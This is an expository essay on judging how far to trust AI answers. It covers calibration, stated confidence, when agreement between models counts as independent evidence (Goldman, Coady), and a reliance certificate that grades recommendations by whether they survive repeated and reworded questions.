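An explanation can help a reader judge how reliable an answer is even if she can't assess the argument. Suppose testers have found that an app is right about haze 97% of the time when it looks up current readings and 70% of the time when it doesn't. If its explanation links to this morning's readings, she can open the link and infer that the app probably looked them up and that the 97% figure applies, even if she doesn't know what the readings mean.

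### Does the model's confidence mean anything?

Some answers come with a stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure". A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

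To choose which answers to believe, a reader needs a model's confidence to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her identify which answers to doubt.

The internal probabilities in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had this property to a useful degree, so the researchers worked out what would happen if the wording of an explanation matched them. From the judgements they had already collected, they kept only those where the explanation contained "I am not sure" for a low internal probability, "I am somewhat sure" for a middling one and "I am sure" for a high one. In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones.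 People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, presumably because knowing that C is doubtful doesn't help them choose between A, B and D.

People who use an app rarely see the model's internal probabilities. When a model writes that it is 90% sure, it generates that figure as text, and the figure may not match the internal probability. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) reviews earlier work on such statements. On some tasks with known answers, the statements predicted which answers were right, sometimes better than the internal probabilities did. But models were often overconfident, and the quality of the statements depended on the model, the task and how the researchers asked. A reader therefore has reason to trust "90% sure" only if someone has tested how often the model she is using is right when it says this, on questions like hers.

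### When several answers agree

If the woman asks the app again, or asks a different model, and gets "Canadian smoke" again, she may feel more confident. Goldman explains when she should be. Suppose source *X* has said that *H* is true and source *Y* now agrees. Her odds on *H*, already revised to take account of *X*, should be multiplied by

P(*Y* agrees | *X* said *H*, and *H* is true) / P(*Y* agrees | *X* said *H*, and *H* is false).

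If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, the probability that they agree with him is 1 whether he is right or wrong, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. If *Y* agrees with *X* only 40% of the time, but equally often when *X* is right and when *X* is wrong, the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

Suppose her app's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a second model would agree with it 90% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. If the second model agrees, the chance that the answer is right rises to about 95%. But if both models learned from the same news stories to blame Canada for summer haze, the second might agree 90% of the time whether or not the answer was right, and the chance would stay at 80%.

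Asking the same model repeatedly can show a reader that its first answer was partly luck, but a mistake it learned in training may recur every time. Two models, one using air monitors and the other satellite images, would provide better evidence because they would probably make mistakes on different days. Goldman adds that a second person can provide extra support even after hearing the first person's reasons, if the second looks for objections the first hadn't considered. So asking a second model to look for errors in the first model's explanation may provide more support than asking it the same question, if the second model is good at finding errors.

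Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative if the woman doesn't know how good the guru is, because learning that a sensible person chose to follow him may raise her opinion of him. Similarly, if a careful weather service builds an app on the same model, the app will repeat the same answers, but the service's choice is some evidence that the model is good at weather.

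### Varying the case

Many questions put to models have no answer that anyone can look up later, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for a college student. Vardi and Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate" for recommendations of this sort. It ignores the model's explanation and tests whether the recommendation survives changes to the question. There are four sets of tests:

- *Repetition.* The testers ask the same question ten more times.
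- *Rewording.* They swap the order of the options, ask which is worse instead of which is better, or substitute words with nearly the same meaning.
- *Narrower cases.* They ask about engineering students, for example.
- *Broader or related cases.* They ask about students in general, or about pupils in high school.

A recommendation that changes when the question is repeated or reworded gets the lowest grade, "no warrant", meaning there is no support for relying on it. One that passes those tests but changes in some narrower case has "conditional" warrant. If it changes only in a broader or related case, its warrant is "basic", and if it never changes, its warrant is "strong". The "conditional" grade may be the most useful to a reader. If the model recommends a tablet for college students but a laptop for engineering students, an engineering student learns that the general advice doesn't apply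 to her.

Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to compare the grades with, so they tested the grades indirectly. They gave seven models 100 everyday and professional choices and put each choice to about 20 people. For all seven models, people agreed with each other more on questions where the model's recommendation had a higher grade, and the link was statistically significant for six. The grades also captured information that the models' stated confidence didn't. In another test, domain experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions and decided in advance which grade each deserved. For all six models in this test, the certificate's average grade never fell as the experts' grade rose, and a statistical test supported the upward trend for five.

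People can agree on a mistake, and a model trained on their writing may learn it, so the link with human agreement is weaker evidence than a link with the truth would be. The rules are also strict, since one changed answer fails a whole set of tests. A model that picks the laptop 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of picking it ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰). Vardi and Sedoc record the number of changes as well as the grade, so a reader could tell a single change from frequent ones.

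More seriously, a model can also pass by never changing its recommendation. If it recommends laptops to everyone, whatever they need, its recommendation will survive every change and earn the top grade. The results with the experts' questions suggest that the models tested weren't generally like this, because they changed their recommendations more often where experts thought they should. But we can't tell from the grade for a single recommendation whether the model kept it for a good reason.

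With a factual question, the woman in Knoxville could change the facts she gives the app. If she told it that the air monitors were reading normal and the humidity was 95%, and its answer was still Canadian smoke, she would have good reason to stop believing it.
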